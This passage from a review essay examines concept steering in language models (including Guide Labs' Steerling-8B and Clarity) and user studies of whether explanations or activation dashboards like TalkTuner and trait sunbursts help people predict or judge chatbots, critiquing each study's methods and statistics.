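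Jørgensen and Hansen therefore chose and labelled the features differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag. They dropped features with little estimated influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength separately for each one. Steering then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still trailed prompting. This is good evidence that poor labels and selection caused much of the earlier failure. But a user who picked an arbitrary concept from the dictionary might not get similar results, because the method keeps only features that pass two filters.

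Steering may be better suited to removing a concept than to adding one. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on stopping a model from using regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, in its code. Sparse autoencoders gave the best available trade-off. Asking a model to avoid something puts the unwanted topic into the prompt, and a later message may ask for it again, while an edit stays in place whatever the user types. That reasoning is plausible, but a single coding task can't establish it, and AxBench tested only adding concepts.

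### A model built for editing

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, argues that steering disappoints because researchers apply it to models that nobody designed for it. Its answer is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 labelled concepts built in. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it works. Steerling-8B starts from a block of blanks and fills in several at a time, which makes it a diffusion language model. Before it chooses any words, a concept module splits its final activations into a sum:

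activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has its own vector, which the module multiplies by its estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. The model learned the unknown concepts without labels. Word scores depend linearly on the sum of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept added to each word's score. This doesn't guarantee that a concept's label is accurate or that its meaning is confined to its own vector. If some of the model's information about landlords is stored in the unknown concepts or the remainder, suppressing the known concept won't remove it. Guide Labs trains the model to keep the known and unknown parts separate, which should reduce this problem.

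To amplify a concept, the software adds its vector to the activations at the positions that are still blank, from a chosen layer onwards. Guide Labs emphasises that this vector is part of the model, whereas other steering methods have to estimate one afterwards. This is an advantage in the concept module, where the model uses the vector directly. It is less clear that the vector means the same thing in the earlier layers, where the software also adds it. The company's claim that control without prompts is impossible in other existing models is too strong, since the same paper cites several earlier methods that do it.

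Some concept vectors affect word scores much more than others, so the software sets each vector's strength by dividing a fixed target by the largest increase that one unit of the vector can give any word's score. With a target of 10, a concept that can add 2 points per unit gets a strength of 5, and one that can add only 0.5 gets a strength of 20. The same slider setting should then have a similar maximum effect for every concept, at least on the words that the vector favours directly.

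A concept raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, so suppressing it by subtracting its whole contribution makes the second group more likely. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The software now subtracts only from words whose scores the concept raises, and also pushes the activations away from the concept. Any slider that allows negative values probably has the same problem, because the opposite of a concept vector doesn't have to mean anything.

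Building in the concepts makes the model somewhat less capable, according to Guide Labs' own figures. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Guide Labs presents this as a success for the design, and the loss is modest if the figures hold up.

The evidence on steering also comes from the company. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and had a language model score the outputs. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen takes the harmonic mean of the two steered averages, 0.997, and concludes that both scores remain high. But averaging before combining the scores can hide failures that AxBench's text-by-text scoring would catch. If half the texts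 scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text had failed on one of the two measures. The test also had no prompting baseline, so it can't show that steering Steerling-8B works better than prompting it.

Guide Labs has since built a chatbot around an instruction-following version of the model. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced it in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Its steering button lets the user search for a concept and amplify or suppress it. A Compare panel shows how the edited reply differs from the original, and an Explanations panel lists the concepts behind the whole chat or any passage the user clicks. In one demonstration, the chatbot answered a question about African fauna by describing land animals, but described fish when "Marine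 Sea Life" was amplified. Plant and Guo admit that a user could often get the same result by rewording the prompt, and see suppression as the stronger case for steering.

In Plant and Guo's example of suppression, a model asked to describe a computer scientist described a man. After they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the new description was gender-neutral. The label doesn't mention gender, so a user who wanted to fix the bias would have had little reason to choose it, and the edit may well have changed how the model writes about people in general. Plant and Guo say the result should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. One neutral description is weak support for that, because it doesn't test whether the model would treat a man and a woman with the same CV alike.

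## How is a person's understanding of a model measured?

Most studies measure people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict what it will do next. People may feel that they understand a chatbot better after watching a slider change its reply, and their predictions test whether they do.

Suppose a letting agency has a model that accepts or rejects rental applications. It looks at income, references, pets and time at the last address, and relies mostly on the last of these. Participants in a study don't know this and have to discover it. A researcher could test them with these questions:

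| Test | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output on a new input | An applicant earns £2,600 a month, has a cat and spent seven months at her last address. Will the model accept her? |
| Predicting the effect of a change | The model rejected her. Would it have accepted her if she had spent four years there? |
| Finding the model's errors | Whom is the model most likely to reject wrongly: pet owners, people on low incomes, or people who move often for work? |
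| Self-rated understanding | How far do you agree, from 1 to 7, that you understand how the model decides? |

Researchers use the term "forward simulation" for predicting a model's output on a new input, and "counterfactual simulation" for predicting the effect of a change. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) takes both from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim.

The same person can do well on one test and badly on another. A participant who has noticed only that long tenancies help can say what effect a four-year tenancy would have, but to predict the decision on a whole application she also needs to know how much income and references count. To find errors, she has to know about tenants as well as the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi et al., 2021) cites a study of models that estimate property values, in which people could predict the estimates of a linear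 model with two attributes but not one with eight. They couldn't correct any of the models' mistakes.

### What a sound test controls for

Participants who used a tool may correctly predict 75% of the letting model's decisions even if the tool didn't help them, since anyone who sees enough decisions will notice some patterns. To isolate the tool's effect, a study needs a group that sees the same applications and decisions without the tool, or a first round in which the same people work without it. The test applications also have to be new, or participants can answer from memory.

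The tool must not show the model's prediction during a test of whether a person can predict it. LIME, a popular explanation method, displays a predicted probability along with the reasons for it, so a person can read off the prediction without understanding the model. Most researchers avoid this by removing the explanations during the test.

Knowledge of the task can also be mistaken for knowledge of the model. If the letting model is right about 90% of applicants, someone who judges every applicant correctly will predict 90% of its decisions without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect model answers, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. They also made participants answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few cases would look better than it is.

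Lastly, researchers need to score participants' answers against a reference that doesn't come from the tool. This is easy for predictions, because the reference is what the model does. But if participants rate a quality such as sycophancy and researchers score them against the gauge they have just seen, anyone who copies the gauge gets a perfect score. The calibration error that chatbot studies report may have this problem.

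### Explanations that people could only read

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates, who had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, could predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal attributes to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

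Each student received one of five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, then lists and weights the words or attributes that matter most. Anchor gives a rule under which the network would very probably give the same answer. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that changes the answer. Prototype shows the known example that the network treats as most similar to the input. A Composite version combined all four.

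For forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers on the new inputs again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the network's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the network's answer to the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer.

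Across 2,166 responses, accuracy before explanations averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. No other combination of method and data produced a clear gain. LIME added about one point on film reviews, and the Composite explanations added 0.3 points on the income data. When both kinds of data were pooled, Prototype raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points but did not improve forward simulation accuracy.

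The negative results are weaker than they look, because some conditions had only three or four complete tests. Most of the intervals extend about ten points either way, so a useful effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The positive results also need caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty would look significant by chance. Seeing the examples a second time might also have helped by itself, but probably not much, since accuracy hardly changed in most conditions.

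In one of their failures, the network gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor's explanation consisted only of that word. The altered review said "teary" instead and had two other changes, and the network rated it negative. Anchor had identified a word that was enough for a positive rating, but this didn't help students predict the rating once the word was gone. After seeing explanations of various kinds, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right on this item. A panel that lists the concepts active during a reply has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how the model would respond without them.

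### Explanations that people could experiment with

Hase and Bansal's students could only read explanations, but Arora and colleagues let people edit the input and watch the prediction, the model's confidence and the explanation change as they typed. Their study used two models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do little better than guessing, so participants would have few ideas of their own to rely on. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. The other was BERT, a neural language model trained further for this task. Both were right almost 90% of the time.

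Participants first guessed whether the model would call a review genuine or fake. They then saw its answer and had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its answer. The edited review had to describe the same stay, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't invent rude staff. In 20 training reviews, highlights marked the words that the explanation method identified as important. Another 10 test reviews, mixed in with the training reviews, had no highlights. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's response to about 225 texts.

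Arora and colleagues split the 173 participants into seven groups of about 25. One group for each model never saw explanations. For BERT, the explanations came from LIME, from integrated gradients (which score words by how sensitive the network's output is to them), or from a simple word-weight model trained to copy BERT's answers. The last group also saw the 20 words that this simple model associated most strongly with each answer.

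| Model and explanation in training | Correct predictions | Answers flipped in test | Confidence drop in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
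| BERT, imitator's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved prediction, and every group scored fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Arora and colleagues consider this stronger negative evidence than earlier studies had produced, because participants could test any idea on the model and because even the exact weights of a simple model didn't help. But the score averages all 30 predictions, including the early ones people made before they had learned anything, so it may hide some improvement towards the end.

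The editing results were better. After the explanations were removed from the screen, people who had seen the word lists flipped BERT's answer on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. They also lowered its confidence by 23.6 points instead of 9.2. People who saw the imitator's weights without the lists made smaller gains that could be due to chance. For the logistic regression, the paper's text reports the extra drop of 3 points in confidence as significant, but the interval in its regression table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero, so this result is less certain.

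A tool can seem much more helpful than it is if people are tested only while its explanations are visible. In the training reviews, people who could see the logistic regression's weights flipped 36.7% of its answers, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. Once the highlights were removed, the difference shrank to one percentage point.

Participants in the best group had learned some words that push BERT towards "fake" or "genuine", but they couldn't tell how all the words in a review would combine. They had gained control over the model's output without getting better at predicting it, and the same could easily happen with a steering slider.

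### Why an admissions study found a gain

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues found that interactive explanations did improve people's understanding. They built a linear model that sorted applicants to a graduate programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores and grades. The applicants' profiles were artificial but based on statistics from a real university.

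In one study, 199 online participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update, while two others could only browse fixed profiles. One group of each kind also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone took the same 12-question quiz. Five questions asked for the model's decision on a profile or for the strongest of three applicants. Four asked which change would help an applicant most, such as a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score. The remaining three asked about attributes whose names the researchers had replaced with labels like "Unnamed Attribute 1". This controlled for prior assumptions, because people assume that better grades help, whatever the model does.

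The control group got 4.6 questions right on average. Browsing profiles raised this to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance, and browsing with the bar chart raised it to 6.0. People who could change the attributes scored 6.9 without the chart and 7.5 with it. Cheng and colleagues estimate that people using interactive interfaces got 2.06 more questions right than those using static ones. Going by the group averages, the gain is smaller but still clear, at about 1.5 to 1.8 questions, apparently because they counted the control group as static in their regression.

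Cheng and colleagues estimate that the interactive versions took 4.75 minutes longer than the static ones. The control group spent 4.8 minutes, those who browsed spent 6 to 7.5, and those who could change attributes spent 10 to 12. The study can't separate what people learned by experimenting from what they learned by spending longer on the problem.

The two experiments varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues let all participants alter the input, including those who saw no explanations, so their study measured how much highlights help people who can already experiment. Cheng and colleagues measured the benefit of experimenting over reading alone. People may well learn from trying things out and gain little more from highlights.

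They also tested different kinds of knowledge. Seven of the 12 quiz questions were about the effect of a change, and the BERT participants with word lists got better at finding effective changes. The admissions model was also much easier to learn, because it added up 15 labelled attributes in a familiar setting, whereas a hotel review can contain any words.

Part of the interactive groups' gain may come from using the tool during the quiz rather than from better understanding. Cheng and colleagues describe the time they measured as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, which suggests that the tool stayed open. If so, participants in these groups could answer some questions by entering the numbers and reading the result. Anyone who did this throughout should have scored close to 12, so not everyone can have done so. Repeating the quiz with the tool closed would show whether this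 explanation is right.

### Feeling that one understands

Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect but a poor substitute for the others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the bar chart improved quiz scores without raising people's ratings of their own understanding, perhaps because the chart showed them how complicated the model was. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, and these ratings did not predict whether the students got the next question right. The Composite explanations were among the best rated but brought no clear improvement.

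People may read too much into explanations that are easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to judge statements that an explanation supported and statements it gave no information about. People understood charts of feature importance and of the model's decision regions better than the other formats, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation. A gauge is very easy to read, so its users may be especially prone to conclude that a concept with a high reading caused the reply.

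Self-ratings may be least informative when the tool is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated classifier sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch but didn't show which one it contained, so it could stay on the screen during the test without giving away the answer. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people correctly predicted the classifier's choice 69% of the time when the heatmap was in exactly the right place, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 62.5% when the heatmap overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 54.4% with 70% overlap, and 52.5% with 55% overlap.

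People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct. Baer and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and a heatmap over an artificial line differs considerably from a concept gauge. Still, the finding suggests that a faithful reading affects both what people learn and whether they can tell that they have learned it. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted no better than chance, though others predicted very well, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern.

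### Tests on language models

All these experiments used classifiers or simple algorithms with a few possible answers. Predicting a language model's output is harder, so recent studies limit the task to narrow questions.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

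In Hong and Roth's study, people's confidence rose a great deal with explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. This supports a gloomier reading than the paper's conclusion that explanations help people understand the model. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. The results depended heavily on how the question was altered. When the alteration changed an assumption, such as replacing a king with a president, people with explanations were right only 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

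Reading a model's reasoning doesn't seem to work much better. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the step-by-step text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving school arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Then they asked 80 people which of four sentences, when deleted, had changed the later one. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

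In one item, the later sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres. Removing the earlier sentence that contained this figure made no difference, but without a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, the model began planning instead. The test is rather severe, because a sentence counts as changed even if the model only says the same thing a little later. Still, the result shows that sentences which look like filler can affect what comes next, and that readers don't notice. Neither this study nor Hong and Roth's gave people a concept to edit, so neither shows whether steering would have taught them more.

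Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use another language model as the participant. This produces more positive results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested helped a second model predict the tested model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the predictor and found that rewriting explanations in more fluent language did not necessarily make them more useful. But people and models may not learn the same things from explanations. Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the judges' accuracy by about 15 and 31 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people had answered, the judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time.

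*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can score well at predicting a classifier's answers without using the explanation, for example by doing the task itself. Half of the classifier's answers in the test were correct and half were incorrect, so always giving the true answer would score only 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% with no examples or explanations, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. For a group of medical professions, a concept described with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" led to exactly the same average score as one described with "Scholarship" and "Professor".

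Hiding the class names is supposed to prevent this, but it creates another shortcut. If the classifier's answer appears as "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", an explanation can score well just by revealing which profession the code stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an otherwise empty explanation that revealed only this, and it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a baseline in every test of this kind and raising the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the procedure they examined, had already warned that simulated users can't replace studies with people and are better used to decide which of those studies are worth paying for.

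## Do people judge a chatbot better when they see its internal state?

People like seeing a chatbot's internal state and say it helps them, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them better judges of the chatbot. In three user studies, people saw readings from a language model's activations. The TalkTuner study mostly gathered opinions and comments. In *Neural Transparency*, by Karny and colleagues, participants predicted their chatbot's behaviour only before they saw the display. A larger 2026 study by Karny and colleagues scored people's judgments after they used a display and found an improvement, but it took the correct answers from the same scores that the display showed.

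### TalkTuner's estimates of its user

TalkTuner's probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation, even if the user has mentioned none of them. Each attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a confidence percentage.

Users can change an estimate with two arrows beside its bar. One sets a category, such as "male", to 100%, and the other sets it to 0%. The software then steers the model towards the new value and regenerates the answer, so the user can compare the two versions.

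The 19 participants were 11 women and 8 men. Sixteen were students or researchers, ten had a postgraduate degree, and all had used chatbots before. They asked for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, could see the dashboard for another, and could also change its values for the third. They thought aloud as they worked and gave a short interview at the end.

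The study measured the dashboard's accuracy but not the participants'. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers hadn't asked about socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that estimate.

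These figures measure how often the chatbot's estimate of the user was right, not whether the dashboard was faithful to the chatbot. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The estimate was wrong, but it explained the suggestions. The researchers saw several cases like this, which are modest evidence that the dashboard was faithful.

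Participants' responses were mostly favourable. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see the chatbot's estimates at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Seven participants felt that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, though five found it uncomfortable to see themselves classified and some worried about privacy. Participants filled in the questionnaire only after using both the ordinary chatbot and the full dashboard, so their answers don't distinguish the value of reading the estimates from the value of changing them.

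Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many by changing one of the chatbot's estimates about them and comparing the results, which a read-only dashboard would not have allowed. One had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to 8 days, which the researchers hadn't expected. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male.

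Still, a single comparison can't show that the edit shortened the trip. The study also didn't test whether participants could apply what they had found. For example, a researcher could have asked them to predict whether the chatbot would also recommend a shorter exercise plan to someone it had classified as having low socioeconomic status, then compared their predictions with those of people who had used the ordinary chatbot. The study therefore shows that people can find interesting behaviour with the dashboard, but not how accurate their mental models of the chatbot were afterwards.

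Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the estimates, and several of those who found stereotyped answers trusted it less. It is reasonable to trust a chatbot less if it gives women worse answers, but harder to justify trusting it more because it guessed a user's age correctly. A correct guess is little evidence that its exercise plan is good.

### A trait diagram for people designing a chatbot

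In *Neural Transparency*, 80 adults in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot for emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with it, they predicted where their prompt would place the chatbot on eight scales, each running from one trait to its opposite, such as sycophantic to honest. Then 42 of them saw a "sunburst" diagram, a ring of wedges in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. The other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt.

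People's predictions rose and fell with the model's trait scores. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce a more empathetic chatbot. They were much worse at predicting the scores themselves, and on average misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny, and far less serious, than the scores indicated, which Karny and colleagues describe as optimism.

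The figure of 11 out of 15 probably overstates how badly people judged the chatbot. Participants gave only eight ratings, but the researchers split each into two opposite traits, so one rating could count as two errors. Expecting too much humour and too little seriousness is the same mistake, but it counted twice. Honest and sycophantic also counted separately, as did casual and formal, so six of the 11 errors came from three scales.

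Some of the errors may also come from the scoring. The scoring method could misplace the zero point between "funny" and "serious", and everyone would then appear to expect too much humour. Participants also didn't know what the scale meant. A score of 100% matched the most extreme prompts the researchers had generated, but someone who predicted 9 out of 10 for empathy may have meant only that the chatbot would be very kind. The researchers acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

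The study can't show whether the diagram improved predictions, because participants made all of their predictions before anyone saw it. The diagram made no clear difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour. It didn't change how they worked, either. The diagram group wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts and the control group 1.58, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. Yet people rated the diagram's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

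Karny's team offers the possible explanation that the task was too easy. Almost any sensible prompt will produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and both groups rated their success in getting the character they wanted at about 6 out of 7. People who are happy with their chatbot have little reason to revise it, even if the diagram is good.

### What a rise in trust would mean

After the chat, the diagram group rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the control group (p = .042). This is the study's main positive result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. The diagram group reported slightly more trust before seeing the diagram, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Trust after the chat was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons that was statistically significant.

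Karny and colleagues suggest that people trusted the chatbot more because they could see how their prompt translated into activations, and that this supports informed consent without giving them a false sense of control. Even if the diagram did raise trust, this interpretation seems generous. Consent is better informed only if people have learned something true about the chatbot, and nobody tested whether they had.

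In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations of charts about a model's decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Their trust seemed to rise because they felt they understood more. In *Neural Transparency*, people didn't feel any better able to predict the chatbot, so any extra trust probably came from something else, perhaps just the reassurance of seeing a technical diagram.

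People may also trust an explanation that is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine explanations when they saw each kind separately. A diagram of invented scores might therefore have raised trust as much as the real one.

A better test would include some chatbots that deserve less trust. A useful diagram should lower people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot and raise or maintain it in an honest one. One participant asked for honesty in the prompt and noticed that the diagram didn't show honesty as a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information. But a single case could be a coincidence, and the overall rise in trust doesn't show whether people trusted the right chatbots.

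### Following a chatbot's traits through a conversation

In the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues had 246 adults each take part in two sessions, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a bold, opinionated chatbot that was willing to play any character. The order varied between participants. In each session, people read the chatbot's system prompt and rated the chatbot on six traits, from -10 to +10. They then chatted with it about anything they liked for ten minutes and rated it again.

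Nobody had a display in the first session, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. For the second session they assigned people at random to three conditions:

| Condition | People | What they saw beside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 81 | Definitions of the traits |
| Fixed display | 85 | A sunburst based only on the system prompt |
| Live display | 80 | A sunburst that changed after every message, with a drift panel |

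The drift panel shows the history of one trait at a time. Each turn of the conversation adds a dot between two opposite labels, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic". Lines connect the dots, so a gradual change looks like a slope and a sudden one like a jump. When a user clicks a dot, the sunburst returns to its state at that turn and the chat scrolls to that turn's message.

Several traits may move at once, so people can easily miss an important change. After each message, the software therefore finds the trait that has moved furthest, switches the drift panel to that trait and posts a notice in the chat, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic".

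The main outcome was calibration error. The researchers rescaled each rating to run from -1 to 1, subtracted the model's average score for that trait over the conversation, and squared the difference. They averaged the six squares and took the square root:

error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

Squaring the gaps gives large ones extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.3 on five traits and by 1.2 on the sixth has an average gap of 0.45 but a calibration error of 0.56.

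In the first session, errors were mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, and talking to the chatbot seemed to make people's judgments worse. The error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't form an accurate mental model from the replies alone. But the error would also rise if the replies informed people well about the chatbot's behaviour and the scores measured something other than that behaviour.

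In the second session, people with either display had a lower calibration error than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36). People with the live display also had a lower error than those with the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = .037). The displays helped mainly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot. Everyone had the same amount of time to chat, so extra practice can't explain the result.

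The evidence for the live display's advantage is tentative. The advantage appeared when the researchers compared ratings with the average score, but not when they used the score at the start or end of the conversation, and they had not registered their hypotheses in advance. If the advantage is real, it could have come from the moving sunburst, the drift panel or the notices, because the live group had all three. People checked the live display more often than the fixed one, but they found the fixed one clearer.

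The study also reports that the displays kept people from becoming overconfident. People in the control group rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end of the study than at the beginning (p = .046), while the display groups showed no significant increase. This suggests an effect but doesn't establish one, because a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differed, and the researchers report no direct comparison. The control group's trust also rose, by 0.27 points. In *Neural Transparency*, trust was higher among people with the diagram, so the two studies don't show a consistent effect of trait displays on trust.

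### Were participants reading the answers off the screen?

Participants got a low calibration error by agreeing with the trait scores, which the displays showed them. They could therefore do well by believing the display, whether or not it represented the chatbot accurately.

The problem is clearest in the ratings people gave before the chat. In the second session, people in the display groups could see the sunburst while they filled in the form, and their answers were scored against the numbers used to draw it. This comparison produced the largest effect on calibration error in the study (d = −0.49). The researchers reasonably describe it as mainly a check that people could read the display, but their abstract also presents it as an improvement in anticipating the chatbot's behaviour.

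Karny and colleagues reply that people could not simply copy an answer for the ratings after the chat, because judging the whole conversation meant combining many readings. They conclude that people must have built a mental model that included feedback from the display.

This point has some merit. If people in the live group had copied the last reading they saw, they should have come closer to the final score than people with the fixed display, but they did not clearly do so. The fixed display showed only the score from the system prompt, never the average score.

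But the researchers did not tell participants to average anything. They only asked them to rate each trait "now that you've observed the conversation", and they say elsewhere in the paper that they did not specify which part of it to rate. The rating form appeared in the chat area, so if the drift panel was still beside it, people could estimate the average from where most of the dots lay.

Even people who had to do this from memory would be remembering the display. If the empathy gauge had been connected to a random vector, a careful user could still watch it, remember that it had mostly been around −0.4, and enter −0.4 on the form. That user would have combined readings over a whole conversation without learning anything about the chatbot's empathy. The reply therefore answers the objection that people copied a single number, but the measure is still circular.

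The displays may also have helped by teaching people how the scale works. If every score in a conversation were 0.4 or −0.4, someone who entered zero for all six traits would have an error of 0.4, well below most people's error in the first session. People who had watched the gauges might have learned that extreme readings were rare and chosen more moderate ratings, which would lower their error even if they understood the chatbot no better.

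Karny's team describes two participants who used their displays very differently. P234, who had the fixed display and said that it guided the ratings, judged the assistant mildly sycophantic, although its score had been strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. P234's error was 0.83 against the average scores but only 0.50 against the starting scores, which suggests that the outdated display was still influencing the ratings. P229, who had the live display, expected an empathetic assistant but watched the gauge move with each question about politics or savings. The empathy score averaged −0.46, and P229 rated it −0.4. P229 may have learned how the assistant responds to different subjects or may just have read the gauge well, and the calibration measure can't distinguish between the two.

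The study shows that ordinary people can read a display of six traits and use it to judge a chatbot. This wasn't guaranteed, and it is a necessary step towards understanding the chatbot better. To show that people do understand it better, researchers would need to compare their judgments with something other than the display, such as independent readers' ratings of the transcripts. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a comparable check, in which three experts rated 200 replies for personality traits and their ratings correlated at 0.91 on average with a language model's. Researchers could also take the display away and ask people to predict the chatbot's next replies, or give some people a display of meaningless scores. If this last group's ratings moved just as far towards the scores they saw, the gain in calibration would mostly reflect belief in the display.

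### When the replies and the score disagree

Participant P224 gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score averaged −0.38. P224 had the live display while asking the role-playing chatbot about making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator, and looked at it but decided to judge the replies directly. Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use information that was on the screen.

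Whether P224 was wrong depends on what the rating was supposed to describe. The researchers say the task asked how the chatbot had behaved. A chatbot's behaviour towards a user consists of its replies, and the researchers agree that these replies read as supportive. The correct rating of behaviour should therefore be based on the text, preferably as judged by several independent readers rather than one participant.

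The score could still accurately measure something that the text hides, which is the researchers' argument for using activations. Hidden sycophancy is easy to imagine, but it is less clear what hidden coldness would mean in a chatbot that keeps giving kind replies. The score would deserve more weight than the text only if it predicted something a reader could not, such as the chatbot becoming dismissive later in the conversation, but nobody tested this.

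The way the researchers built the score is also a reason not to trust it over the text. A language model read the replies and decided which ones counted as examples of empathy. Because the text was the standard for making the vector, a later conflict between the two is at least as likely to come from an error in the vector.

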